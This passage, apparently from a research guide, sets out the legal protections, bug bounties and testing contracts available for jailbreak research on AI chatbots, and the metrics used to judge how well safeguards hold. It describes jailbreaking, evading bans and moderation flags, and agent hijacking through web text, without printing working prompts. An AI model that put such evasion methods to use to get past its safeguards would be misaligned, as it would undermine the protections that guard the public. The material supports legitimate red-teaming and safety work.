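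- using jailbreak prompts to get past a model's safeguards
- creating a new account after a ban or suspension
- getting around limits on how quickly a user can send requests

Researchers didn't need an exemption to use these techniques because the law didn't prohibit them. A researcher threatened with a section 1201 lawsuit over a jailbreak prompt can now cite the Copyright Office, which advises on exemptions to the law.

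The Office's reasoning is still weaker than an exemption, because a court could read the law differently. It also covers the listed techniques only when a researcher uses them alone. Suppose a company ships a small model inside a phone app and encrypts the file. A tester who breaks the encryption to study the model's refusals has done more than write a prompt. The existing exemption may apply if the tester is looking for a security flaw, but it probably doesn't if the aim is to measure racial bias, and the Center thinks section 1201 likely still prohibits that work.

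In the Office's view, opening a replacement account doesn't violate section 1201. But the researcher may still have broken the terms of service and, after *Power Ventures*, might face a claim under the CFAA.

### The 2027 copyright rulemaking

The next set of Section 1201 exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) includes the exemption for good-faith security research. In *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office says it intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew serious opposition. Security researchers can therefore expect to keep their current protection.

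The prospects for a new AI exemption look poor. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the Office received 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions and sorted them into ten classes. Those that Gayed names concern captions, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair, and none concerns AI research. The topics include "jailbreaking", but only in the sense of removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a device such as a phone or a television.

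Gayed also quotes the Office confirming that an existing exemption lets some academic researchers circumvent digital locks to compile training data for AI models. The exemption helps researchers who need copies of books or films, but it does not apply to attacks on a chatbot's safeguards.

Supporters of new exemptions, and neutral commenters, have until December 7, 2026, to submit evidence. Opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22. A researcher who wants to take part can first check the official notice to see whether any of the ten classes covers AI testing. If none does, the next regular opportunity is the cycle for exemptions starting in October 2030, because the deadline for new petitions passed on August 24, 2026.

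### European and British law

EU rules on hacking also depend on permission. A 2013 directive requires member states to criminalize serious cases of bypassing a security measure to access a computer system "without right". Access with the owner's authorization isn't "without right", so a safe harbor should help in Europe too, but each country writes its own offenses and defenses. Since 2023, for example, Belgium has protected people who look for security flaws without permission if they meet strict conditions, including prompt reporting to the owner and the national cybersecurity authority.

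Unlike HackerOne's clause, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI should also protect admitted evaluators from account suspensions. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, but Meta declined. If a signatory closes an evaluator's account, the evaluator could complain to the European Commission, which oversees the AI Act's rules for these models, but probably couldn't sue under the code alone, because it isn't a contract with researchers.

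In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access to a computer a crime. It has no defense for research, and security companies have campaigned for one for years. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. Until Parliament enacts one, British testers have to rely on permission from the company whose system they test. Even if it does, a defense limited to security vulnerabilities might not cover someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison.

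## Using a bug bounty or a testing contract

Researchers who want firmer permission than a general safe harbor gives can join a bug bounty or sign a testing contract. In a bounty, the company writes the rules and sets the same task for every participant. In a contract, the tester and the company can negotiate access, timing and publication, though the company usually has more bargaining power.

### How narrow a bounty's exemption is

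Suppose a biologist is accepted into OpenAI's bounty for biology jailbreaks, which in July 2026 covered GPT-5.6. The biologist is allowed to try to make the model answer the dangerous questions OpenAI has set. The permission doesn't cover using the same prompt to request ransomware, or trying it on Claude. A colleague who wants to help has to be accepted separately.

The biologist should also ask which account the testing will run from. OpenAI requires applicants to have a ChatGPT account and then brings them onto a bounty platform, but its published rules don't mention bans. If flags from the bounty count against their everyday account, a winning jailbreak could get that account banned and cut off access to their other work.

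Some programs may only accept reports, without authorizing the testing that produces them. Anthropic invites researchers to submit cybersecurity jailbreaks they discover in Fable 5, but accepting a report isn't the same as authorizing the weeks of blocked requests that led to it. A researcher should look for explicit permission to test before starting.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (July 2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that could get ChatGPT Agent to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions from a clean chat. The first team to get all ten answered using several different prompts would receive $10,000. OpenAI chose participants by invitation and application. They had to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering every prompt, answer, finding and message.

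The next round had the same prizes and number of questions but a harder task. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), with testing from September 16, required the winning prompt to draw out all ten answers "without prompting moderation". This made the filters part of the challenge, since a prompt that produced ten dangerous answers but set off a monitor on the last one would lose.

That condition is realistic for an attacker who needs many sessions, because flags can lead to a ban, but less so for someone who needs the answers once and doesn't mind losing the account. It also makes a round without a winner hard to interpret, since participants may have obtained prohibited answers and failed only because they were flagged. Researchers should record separately whether participants obtained the answers and whether they avoided being flagged, even if the bounty pays for only one of these outcomes.

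OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened in April and kept the moderation condition. OpenAI cut the number of questions from ten to five, limited the target to GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, and dropped the fixed prize for using several prompts. If the questions are equally hard, a prompt that gets answers to five is weaker evidence of a universal jailbreak than one that gets answers to ten. A jailbreak that works in Codex might not work in ChatGPT.

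On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private program and doubled the top reward to $50,000. GPT-5.5 stayed in scope until July 27, after which only GPT-5.6 was in scope. Researchers can apply at any time by submitting their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts still sign an NDA.

A permanent program suits safeguards that change every few weeks, because the same researchers can return after a repair. But the July announcement describes the task only as a "predefined biosafety challenge". It doesn't give the number of questions or repeat the moderation condition, so an applicant should ask about both. OpenAI tells admitted researchers about changes in scope, so outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether the program now includes GPT-6 Astra.

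None of the four announcements reports how an earlier round went. OpenAI may have doubled the reward because nobody was winning, or because it wanted more skilled attackers for a more capable model. The public can't tell which, and the participants have signed nondisclosure agreements.

### A public bounty without jailbreaks

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched the Safety Bug Bounty, a public program that excludes jailbreaks. It pays for reports of other kinds of misuse, such as text on a website that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information. Such an attack must work at least half the time. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the program runs on the bounty platform Bugcrowd alongside OpenAI's older Security Bug Bounty, which had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023.

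OpenAI may make exceptions for other flaws that lead directly to user harm, if there is a specific fix. A universal jailbreak could lead directly to user harm but have no specific fix, since blocking one prompt often leaves similar ones working. OpenAI points researchers to its private campaigns for jailbreaks in certain areas.

OpenAI's public program does accept reports of ways to evade account restrictions, suspensions and bans. Such reports could help a safeguard researcher estimate how long bans delay users. OpenAI will consider paying a researcher who finds, for example, that banned users can return in five minutes. The program doesn't entitle someone banned during a different study to continue that study from a new account.

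To test both OpenAI's filters and its bans, a researcher might therefore need to join two programs with different rules. Neither offers a standing reward for a jailbreak that produces malware.

Google and Microsoft have set similar limits. When Google opened a separate bounty for AI flaws in October 2025, it excluded jailbreaks and asked people to report harmful content through the feedback tools in its products. It reasoned that such problems take long-term work across many reports, which doesn't suit a program that pays for one flaw at a time. Microsoft's 2025 terms for its Copilot bounty excluded prompt attacks with no security impact on anyone but the attacker. Both companies would pay for an attack that exposed another user's email, but a jailbreak study of Gemini or Copilot needed permission from outside these programs. Either company may have changed its terms since then, so the current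 program pages are worth checking.

### Anthropic's contests

Anthropic has run several bounties for jailbreaks. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* describes a 2024 bounty of up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as weapons and cybersecurity. Participants would attack safeguards that Anthropic hadn't yet released. Anthropic worked with HackerOne and admitted people by invitation, but anyone with relevant experience could apply for an invitation.

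#### The two-month test

In the first contest with published results, a bug bounty, 183 people attacked a prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and none found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic acknowledges that the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost a lot to run. A filter is easier to defend if it can block almost anything suspicious, so the result was weak evidence about a version people would want to use. The reward may also have been too small to keep the best attackers working for two months. One full payment of $15,000 spread over the participants' 3,000 hours comes to $5 an hour.

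#### The public week

Anthropic's public demonstration ran from February 3 to 10, 2025, and had eight levels, one for each question. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chat interactions. On the third day it added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, won the prize for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had promised $30,000 altogether but paid $55,000, because it also rewarded the two entrants who passed every level without qualifying for either prize.

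Anthropic reports 339 participants, and its chart shows the same number passing the first question. The total may therefore leave out people who failed that question, in which case fewer than 4 in 339 of those who tried got to the end.

The contest was easier than attacking a real product for two reasons. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but on a live product it could have fixed weaknesses as it found them.

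The grader, a version of Claude that compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1 percent of submissions, and 10 percent on the fourth question. Anthropic later calculated that better grading would have changed 0.26 percent of all results. The errors probably didn't change who won, because most participants ran the grader again and Anthropic rechecked the two people who had stopped one level short.

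The two contests differed in their questions, time limits, feedback and prizes, so their results don't establish that the classifiers got worse. The public contest does show that a determined outsider could find in six or seven days what 183 people had failed to find in the earlier test.

#### Later programs

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) raised the top reward to $25,000 and invited researchers to attack an updated, unreleased classifier system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The program closed on May 18, and four days later its participants moved to a new one for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal biology jailbreaks that people saw on social media or public forums.

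The Fable 5 program followed in 2026, after the dispute over the model's suspension. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to run it through HackerOne. The program covers cybersecurity jailbreaks but not biology ones. Anthropic's general HackerOne bounty had excluded all jailbreaks in May, so a researcher needs to be sure of using the right program.

Anthropic published an unusually detailed list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block. The list includes malware, ransomware and, for now, exploit development, which security professionals need for legitimate work. The classifiers don't cover cheating at video games, fraud that involves no malware, or tricks that make Claude reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. Anthropic publishes the system prompt anyway.

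A researcher can use the list to choose test requests, but the announcement omits the reward, the admission rules and the publication terms, which matter at least as much to someone deciding whether to spend a month on the work.

### The programs compared

The rewards and admission rules below come from the companies' announcements. "Not given" means the announcement doesn't state the term, though the program's full rules may.

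| Program | Target | Harm area | Admission | Top reward | Secrecy and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | Biology and chemistry | Invitation or application | $25,000 | NDA covers all findings |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | GPT-5 | Biology and chemistry | Invitation or application | $25,000 | NDA covers all findings |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Biology | Invitation or application | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July | NDA covers all findings |
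| OpenAI, from July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Biology | Rolling applications | $50,000 | NDA |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | OpenAI's products | Agent hijacking, leaks, ban evasion; no jailbreaks | Public | Not given | Not given |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Unreleased safeguards | Weapons, cybersecurity and other high-risk areas | Invitation or application | $15,000 | Not given |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chemical weapons | Public | $20,000 | Anthropic's disclosure policy |
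| Anthropic, May 2025 | Unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Invitation or application | $25,000 | Not given |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Fable 5 | Cybersecurity | Not given | Not given | Not given |

No announcement promises participants a right to publish. An NDA may still allow publication with the company's consent. A doctoral student whose thesis depends on the results should ask for that consent in writing before accepting a place, because the company has much more reason to refuse once the jailbreak works.

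### What a contract can add

A contract can give testers access that none of these bounties offers, including models with their safeguards removed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, got this kind of access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. As METR (2026) discloses, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought. In return, METR worked under an NDA, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post.

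METR printed that condition at the top of the post so that readers could take it into account, but readers still couldn't know whether OpenAI had asked for changes. A jailbreak researcher under the same terms could learn a lot about the filters but have trouble sharing the findings.

#### Anthropic's agreements

In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company with some of the access its staff have. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the agreement closest to jailbreak research. Accenture, a consulting company, will attack Anthropic's models, test their safeguards, and assess their alignment. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

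Anthropic is paying Accenture, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. It's right, because an evaluator that hopes to renew a large contract has a reason to soften bad news, even if the contract lets it publish everything.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, on terms that are generous for this field. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic can't veto what the researchers publish. It can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data and details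 of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Other work between METR and Anthropic has had looser limits on redaction. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers therefore have to check the terms of each assessment, because METR's newest agreement may not govern everything it publishes about Anthropic.

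#### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR and three other groups. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they compute an answer, and Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how models behave.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the four evaluators' first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", so their work mostly doesn't concern jailbreaks. For instance, METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. None of the four has announced a test of whether an ordinary ChatGPT user can get past the filters, so the agreements don't yet give robustness researchers a new way in. The terms of the agreements are still useful to anyone negotiating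 a contract.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets those terms out most fully:

- The work lasts six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.
- OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.
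- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full report and can hear disputes.

The ban on publishing results about internal models would be a serious problem for a study of unreleased safeguards. A tester who found that a planned filter was useless could not publish that finding if the model behind the filter were never released.

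Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo can explain publicly what limited its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

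OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce agrees that its own access isn't comparable to an employee's.

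A company's internal messages matter less for a jailbreak study than for an investigation of how the company behaves. A safeguard tester mostly needs to know which layer blocked a request and how many flags would have led to a ban. A contract that supplied those records and allowed publication would help the tester more than working from the company's office.

When assessors publish can matter as much as what they redact. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants assessors to allow time for fixes before they publish. That is reasonable for a working jailbreak, provided the contract sets a date after which the assessor may publish even if the flaw remains. Without such a date, a flaw that OpenAI can't fix could stay secret indefinitely.

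### Whether bounties and contracts are enough

The companies' approach has considerable advantages. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that trusted outsiders can check the company's safety claims and protect it against blind spots. The programs have also produced results that a company might have preferred to avoid. Anthropic reported that four entrants had defeated its classifiers, and it paid them more than it had promised.

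The argument for vetting researchers and keeping their reports private is strongest for biological weapons. A vetted researcher who privately reports a universal biology jailbreak can earn $50,000 and give OpenAI a chance to fix the weakness before anyone misuses it. The public doesn't get a paper about the technique, but a responsible paper would have left out most of the technique anyway. Admitting unvetted applicants would add risk for a fairly small gain in knowledge.

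Private admission has a drawback even there. OpenAI asks for an affiliation and experience, then decides whom to accept. An excellent tester who harshly criticizes the company might never get in, and the published rules don't provide for an appeal. Even government bodies, which have far more bargaining power than an independent researcher, can be turned down. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing.

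The bounties have a larger gap in the harms they cover. The jailbreak bounties in the table deal with weapons and cybersecurity, and none offers a standing reward for getting a chatbot to help with harassment, produce fake intimate images or encourage self-harm. Companies have a fair reason to spend more on weapons safeguards, because weapons could kill far more people. But weapons and cybersecurity are also the areas where safeguards get the most attention, and Davies's team found one model far easier to jailbreak on other topics. Outside testers could therefore find the most failures in areas the bounties don't cover.

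Secrecy limits what other researchers can learn from bounties and testing contracts. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on evaluators' opaque judgment. Cotra is writing mainly about losing control of AI, but the argument applies to jailbreaks too. If a company announces only that nobody won its bounty, readers can't tell whether 300 experts tried for two months or five tried for a few hours.

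Attackers would gain very little from knowing how many people took part, how many hours they spent and how many questions they got the model to answer. Anthropic released such figures in 2025. OpenAI's NDA for the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rounds covers communications as well as findings, so it could prevent a participant from revealing even that they reported a serious jailbreak and received no reply.

Bounties and contracts are a reasonable main route for testing safeguards against biological weapons, if companies publish overall results. They are a poor substitute for a safe harbor in other areas, where researchers have no competition to enter.

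### Choosing a route

Publication is the hardest term to change after signing, so it makes sense to start there. An NDA may suit a security consultant who wants the reward, but an academic who needs a paper or a journalist investigating a company probably shouldn't sign one without a written right to publish by a certain date.

The subject and the access required then narrow the choice:

| What the study needs | Route to try first | What to settle before testing |
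|---|---|---|
| A biology jailbreak in a current OpenAI model, with no need to publish | OpenAI's private bounty | The models in scope, whether flagged answers count, and the risk to the account |
| A cybersecurity jailbreak in Fable 5 | Anthropic's HackerOne program | Whether it authorizes testing or only accepts reports, and the publication terms |
| A way for banned users to return to ChatGPT | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | How many accounts the test may use |
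| Decisions from each filter, a model without safeguards, or immunity from bans | A contract | Redactions, the latest publication date, and the right to report refused requests |
| A harm that no bounty covers, or a comparison of several companies | Written permission from each company, or a safe harbor that covers the work | The number of requests and protection from suspension |

Contracts take time and usually favor established organizations, so a small team should ask for one only if it needs the special access. If it does, METR's October agreement with Anthropic is the best starting point among these examples, because it rules out a veto and limits redactions to categories chosen in advance. For jailbreak work, the team should add a written exemption from bans, if it needs one, and a promise that the filters on its account will match those on the public product.

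Suppose a doctoral student wants to compare how well Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini refuse to write malware, and to publish the results. Anthropic's Fable 5 program might cover the tests on Claude. OpenAI's biology bounty covers none of the study, and joining it could make publishing harder if the NDA later made it unclear which techniques the student could describe.

The student would do better to send all three companies the same short plan, with a fixed list of requests, a limit on attempts and a 90-day wait before publishing any jailbreak. If Anthropic and OpenAI agree but Google doesn't answer, the student has permission to test two chatbots, and can compare those two in the paper and report that Google didn't reply.

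## Measuring how well the safeguards hold

A researcher who tests a chatbot has to decide what to count, and a reader who sees only one figure could badly misjudge the safeguards. Suppose a doctoral student with permission to test a chatbot makes 1,000 jailbreak attempts over 40 hours, and 50 succeed. The best technique gets answers to six of ten prohibited requests, but half of those answers contain serious mistakes. The chatbot also blocks 3 of 100 harmless questions. The student could truthfully report a 5 percent success rate, a score of six out of ten, three useful answers, no universal jailbreak in 40 hours, or a 3 percent false-positive rate.

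### Success per attempt

The success rate per attempt is the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. It is easy to calculate, but it depends heavily on which attempts the tester chose.

In Anthropic's first classifier test, machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded 86 percent of the time against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected only by its trained refusals. With classifiers added, Anthropic reported, the rate fell to 4.4 percent. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, the researchers had first removed prompts that couldn't get a harmful answer even from a model without safety training. This made the test harder, but it also means that 86 percent isn't the chance that a typical jailbreak works.

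The same paper includes a second comparison, on a random tenth of the prompts from the two-month bounty. Claude's trained refusals alone let through about 14 percent of these, and adding both classifiers cut that to 0.5 percent. The rate without classifiers varied with who wrote the prompts, from 86 percent in the first comparison to 14 percent in the second. The classifiers reduced the rate by a more consistent factor, roughly 20 in the first comparison and 28 in the second, although the two used different versions of the classifiers.

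The bounty's result of "no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours" and the automated test's 4.4 percent come from different systems. The bounty's 183 active participants attacked a prototype that refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. The automated test used later classifiers, which were trained to block chemical-weapons information and refused far fewer harmless requests.

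In the automated test, no single way of rewriting the prompts got answers to all ten questions. But in the public demonstration, which also concerned chemical weapons, one team found a universal jailbreak within a week. A fixed set of prompts tests only the techniques its makers thought of.

A low success rate per attempt also offers little protection against someone who keeps trying. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak prompts without help from classifiers. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 93 percent chance in 30. OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts in a separate test, where automated attackers adapt over several turns. The model passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed.

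### Share of requests answered

The number of requests on a list that a single technique can unlock is a more relevant measure for a long harmful project. Participants in Anthropic's bounty submitted 113 reports. When an answer needed only half the detail that an unguarded model would give, nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions. When Anthropic required the full detail, no report answered more than five.

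At the half-detail threshold, four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest. A tester could therefore raise or lower the score considerably by changing the questions. The researchers recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

Adding up results from different techniques can also be misleading. If one technique unlocks the first five questions and another unlocks the last five, their combined score is ten out of ten, though neither is universal. The combined score still matters, because a real attacker can use both. Anthropic therefore also pooled each participant's reports, and at full detail the best participant reached six out of ten.

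Anthropic used that result in a simple model of a process with many steps, assuming a 60 percent chance of a detailed answer at each one. The chance of getting detailed answers to all steps of a ten-step process would be 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 percent, so six out of ten may be much less dangerous than it sounds. But the calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard, and an attacker might find a missing answer in a textbook. Anthropic calls the model illustrative, not a precise estimate.

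### Whether the answers would help anyone

A grader, either a person or another AI model, decides which answers count as successful jailbreaks. A careless grader judges by tone, for example by looking only for refusals. It would wrongly count a success if a chatbot cheerfully agreed to write ransomware but produced code that didn't run. It would also wrongly count a failure if the chatbot began with an apology and a warning but then supplied a working program "for educational purposes".

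For its bounty, Anthropic tried to grade content instead. It collected answers from a model without safeguards and had an AI model turn them into a list of facts that a useful answer should contain. Another AI grader checked how many of those facts each submission contained. An answer counted if its score was at least half the unguarded model's average.

Participants found it easier to fool this grader than to beat the classifiers. Some reworded the question until it was nearly harmless, and others got the model to write very long answers that happened to mention enough of the listed facts. Anthropic concluded that many high-scoring answers were much less helpful than an unguarded model's. Even a model with no safety training gave a successful answer to only about 16 percent of the sampled bounty prompts, probably because many had been reworded so much that they no longer asked for anything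 very harmful.

For the automated test, Anthropic added more checks. One AI model put disguised answers back into plain English, and another looked for refusals. The final grader had to confirm that the answer addressed the original question, covered at least a quarter of the expected topics and included at least two harmful ones. The bounty's threshold was higher, at half, so the 4.4 percent rate and the bounty scores measure different kinds of success.

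Checking answers against a list of facts can still miss bad ones. An answer could cover all the right topics but contain one mistake that ruins the result, and a novice wouldn't notice. Anthropic also found that its grader had trouble distinguishing harmless background knowledge from information someone could act on.

Testers can safely measure part of the damage a jailbreak does to a model's abilities by applying it to difficult but harmless questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports testing Claude Opus 4 this way on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The model scored 74.2 percent normally, but 49 percent under one jailbreak and 32.3 percent under another. With four options per question, guessing would score 25 percent. An attacker using the second jailbreak would get past the safeguards but lose most of the model's scientific ability. Some jailbreaks do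 no such damage, including OpenAI's best automated attack on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Grading errors matter most when real successes are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 answers are truly harmful, a grader that catches all 100 but wrongly marks 1 percent of the rest as harmful will report 1,099 successes, about 11 times the true number. Experts should check every apparent success in a small study and a random sample in a large one. They should also check a sample of the failures, since a grader may miss a harmful answer that contains an apology.

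### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The time experts need to find a universal jailbreak is a useful measure of a safeguard's strength, because a jailbreak that takes weeks to develop will deter more people than one that takes minutes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The Institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and more than seven hours in the later one, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

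The UK government described this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. That claim is too broad, because the comparison covers only two unnamed systems in one heavily defended area. The two times also measure different work, since the 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the seven-hour attack required inventing a new technique.

The UK AI Security Institute warns that progress in safeguards can look rapid or very limited depending on the system and the type of request. Some recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. Even within one kind of misuse, some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. The institute's later results are also evidence against steady improvement. In 2026, the institute took six hours to find a universal cybersecurity jailbreak for GPT-5.5,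 and often only hours to find each new one for GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI, the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

Attack times also depend on the tester. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts. Its testers also often have inside information and accounts exempt from bans, which real attackers lack. Bans could add much more time for an ordinary user.

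Researchers can also change the result by counting only the successful tester's hours. In the test of Anthropic's second-generation classifiers, red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness. The person who found it spent 30 hours. The first figure includes everyone who failed and is 58 times as large. A study should report both figures and explain how it estimated them. For example, Anthropic reported more than 3,000 hours for its first bounty, which was the low end of an estimate of 3,242 to 7,417 hours based on usage logs and participants' own reports.

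#### Why a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to jailbreak

The UK institute found little sign that smarter models are better at resisting attacks. When it compared models' GPQA scores with their attack resistance, the R² was 0.097. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The attacks came from a public competition to make AI agents misbehave, which the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan. The result therefore concerns resistance to existing attacks, and it may not apply to how long it takes to invent a biology jailbreak for a product with classifiers. The institute thinks resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defenses. Its other findings fit this view, but the R² doesn't prove it, because the calculation includes no measure of effort.

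### What Anthropic's second test found

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four versions of Anthropic's safeguards. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got answers to more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight |
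|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage system, with a cheap classifier first | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty |
| Production version, with a check on the model's activations | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The last row is the test of roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. One participant found a high-risk vulnerability, so "no jailbreaks" would be a wrong summary of the result. That attack got answers to more than five of the eight questions but not all of them, so it must have been six or seven. Anthropic's announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, accurately reports one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

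A footnote in the paper gives a strong reason for caution about the third row. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The production version has an extra layer, so the same attacks may not work on it. Still, hundreds of thousands of queries can fail in a bounty even when more skilled people can find a universal jailbreak.

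Anthropic measures robustness by the number of vulnerabilities found per thousand queries. This rate fell from 0.019 for the oldest version to 0.005 for the newest, but the second figure is based on a single vulnerability. If both versions were equally weak and the 14 vulnerabilities fell at random among their combined 893,000 queries, the newest version would have had one or none about 15 percent of the time. The evidence favors the newest version, but less strongly than the nearly fourfold difference suggests.

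For the last two versions, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight test questions, paid more for universal jailbreaks and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Some participants may therefore have had less reason to report a partial success.

### What a run of failures can prove

For universal jailbreaks, the production version's result was a null result, meaning that the testers looked for something and didn't find it. There is a standard way to calculate how common successes could still be. Suppose each of the 198,000 attempts had the same small chance of success, *p*, and no attempt affected another. The chance that all of them would fail is (1 − *p*)^198,000. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this equal to 5 percent:

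(1 − *p*)^198,000 = 0.05

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ 198,000 = 1 ÷ 66,000

If the true chance were higher than 1 in 66,000, so many failures in a row would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this bound for any large test without a success. This shortcut doesn't apply to high-risk vulnerabilities, because the testers found one. For those, the same 5 percent threshold gives a bound of about 1 in 42,000.

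Even on these assumptions, a success rate of 1 in 66,000 isn't very reassuring against automated attacks. UK AISI's automated attack on an Anthropic classifier system used 660,000 queries. At that rate, that many attempts would produce ten successes on average.

The larger problem is that a skilled attacker's attempts aren't independent. Someone guessing the code of an ordinary four-digit lock may need 10,000 tries, because a wrong guess reveals almost nothing. If the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, 40 tries are enough. Jailbreakers learn from partial answers and from which requests the system blocks, so their chance of success can rise from almost nothing to near certainty. An average over everyone's attempts doesn't capture this, so the bound of 1 in 66,000 doesn't apply to such an attacker.

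The total hours spent attacking a safeguard don't reliably measure how well it holds, because some jailbreaks take many hours to develop. The one universal jailbreak against Anthropic's single-exchange classifier took 100 hours. If 1,736 people had each attacked that classifier for an hour, they would have matched the total effort of the later test, but probably none of them would have found the jailbreak.

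Counting people is somewhat better, since different people's results are closer to independent. None of the 183 active participants in Anthropic's first bounty found a universal jailbreak, which gives an upper bound of about 1 in 61 on the success rate. The result is therefore compatible with more than 1 percent of similar people succeeding under similar conditions. The bound doesn't cover people with more skill, more time or better tools.

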